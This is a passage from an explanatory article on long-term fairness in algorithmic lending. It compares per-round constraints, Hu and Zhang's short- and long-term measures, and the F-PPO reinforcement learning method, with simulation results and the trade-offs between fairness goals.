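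For everyone else, the choice depends on how good the forecast is, and people can check an explicit forecast early. Under the plan in the example with high and low scores, the gap is expected to fall from 40 points to 24 in the first round. If it fell only to 38, the lender would have good reason to abandon the plan long before the deadline. A lender that publishes such milestones has a much stronger case for temporary inequality than one that only promises equality in the end.

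### Planning ahead with a constraint in every round

A lender can also plan ahead while still being fair in the present. Deng and colleagues maximise total reward over a fixed number of rounds while requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity in each round. The earlier planner that lent to everyone at an initial loss followed this kind of policy, since it approved both groups at the same rate in every round.

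Their algorithm learns from repeated episodes how people respond to decisions. It counts how often each change follows each decision, adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen, and solves for the best policy that meets the constraint within a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Everyone must have at least a $k^{-1/3}$ chance of approval in episode $k$, so that the algorithm keeps learning about risky applicants. This minimum is 50% in the eighth episode and 10% in the thousandth, so early learning could be expensive for a real lender.

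Once the number of episodes $k$ is large enough, the upper bounds on lost reward and unfairness both shrink at roughly the rate $k^{-1/3}$, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that a person in any state could move to any other state in the next round, whatever the decision, and that the best fair policy gives every applicant some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. These assumptions ensure that a fair policy exists.

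Deng and colleagues tested the method using FICO scores, with eight rounds per episode. They gave the lender a strong built-in bias by making repaid loans worth nine times as much in one group as in the other. The method achieved less unfairness for a given reward than adding a fairness penalty did. This is good evidence that the constraint can restrain a biased lender, but it does not show that the groups' finances become equal. Deng and colleagues say their constraints don't solve the problem of long-term well-being, which they attribute to the difference between what the lender wants and what is good for borrowers.

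### Adding a target for the end

In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) measure short-term and long-term fairness separately. Their short-term measure is how much an applicant's chance of approval would change if the lender saw a different group label, or different values for features that merely stand in for the group. Their long-term measure is how much group membership affects the final decision through features that earlier decisions may have shaped, such as credit scores.

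They train the model to minimise a weighted sum of prediction errors and the two kinds of unfairness. They then simulate the population that the current model would produce, retrain the model on it, and repeat until the model stops changing. The process converges if people's features do not respond too strongly to the decisions.

Hu and Zhang tested the method on five rounds of synthetic loan data and four rounds of Taiwanese credit card data, which they extended by simulation. The table shows results for the final round, with unfairness in percentage points.

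| Model | Synthetic: accuracy | Short-term | Long-term | Credit card: accuracy | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 92% | 17 | 34 | 82% | 1 | 43 |
| Demographic parity | 73% | 23 | 48 | 84% | 7 | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 81% | 2 | 35 | 81% | 8 | 30 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 69% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The method almost eliminated both kinds of unfairness, but it was much less accurate than the unconstrained model. It also had the advantage of being given the true rule by which applicants changed. The other models were trained once on the pooled records from all rounds, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a lender re-imposed a constraint every round. The synthetic data also included the same uneven external drift as the simulation by Dankloff and colleagues, which would have made the groups diverge under any lender.

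The demographic parity model's poor short-term result on the synthetic data shows that two definitions of present fairness can conflict. When the groups' finances differ, a lender can usually equalise approval rates only by treating applicants with the same finances differently, which is unfair by Hu and Zhang's short-term measure.

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) sets a more demanding goal for the end state, that both groups have the same distribution of scores. It measures the remaining difference by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If the distance is 5 points and each extra point changes the chance of approval by at most one percentage point, the groups' approval rates can differ by no more than 5 percentage points. This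 guarantee does not cover an ordinary cut-off, where a single point can turn a refusal into an approval.

The F-PPO program handles the two goals separately. To keep the groups' true positive rates close in the lending test, it measures the gap over the last 300 steps and reverses a new decision if that would narrow the gap. It does this only when the policy gave approval and rejection similar probabilities. With a threshold of 20 points, for example, it could reverse an approval when the probabilities were 55% and 45%, but not when they were 90% and 10%.

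For the long-run goal, the program adjusts its learning signal as follows:

| | Score distributions move closer | Score distributions move apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Present gap within the limit** | Reward | No change |
| **Present gap above the limit** | No change | Penalty |

When the two goals conflict, the long-run adjustment is zero, so the program learns from profit alone, although it can still reverse close decisions.

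In the ML-fairness-gym lending simulation, F-PPO and POCAR, the planning method that penalises unfairness in the learning signal, both kept the gap in true positive rates below 10 points and earned about the same. The groups' score distributions moved steadily closer under F-PPO but further apart under POCAR. Planning ahead is therefore not enough to make the groups equal if the plan includes only a present-day criterion. In Hu and colleagues' simulation of allocating attention between places, POCAR similarly had the best short-term fairness, but its long-term fairness and reward were among the worst.

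### When both demands cannot be met

Making the groups equal in the long run can conflict with demographic parity, and when it does, no method can satisfy both. In the example with high and low scores, the policy that brings both groups to 75% approves all of group $b$ but only about 92% of group $a$, so it violates demographic parity permanently. If the lender has to meet both demands and still approves all high scorers, it must refuse every low scorer. Both groups would then end at 50%, and approval rates would be unequal until they got there.

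The combined methods deal with such a conflict differently. Deng and colleagues assume that a policy meeting their constraints exists and set no target for the end state. Hu and Zhang have the designer set weights that determine how far to compromise on each demand. In F-PPO, the long-run goal has no effect while the conflict lasts.

A structural intervention can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose support for borrowers gave approved low scorers in group $b$ the same 40% chance of rising as those in group $a$. If the lender then approved everyone, it would satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity in every round, and 80% of each group would end up with high scores.
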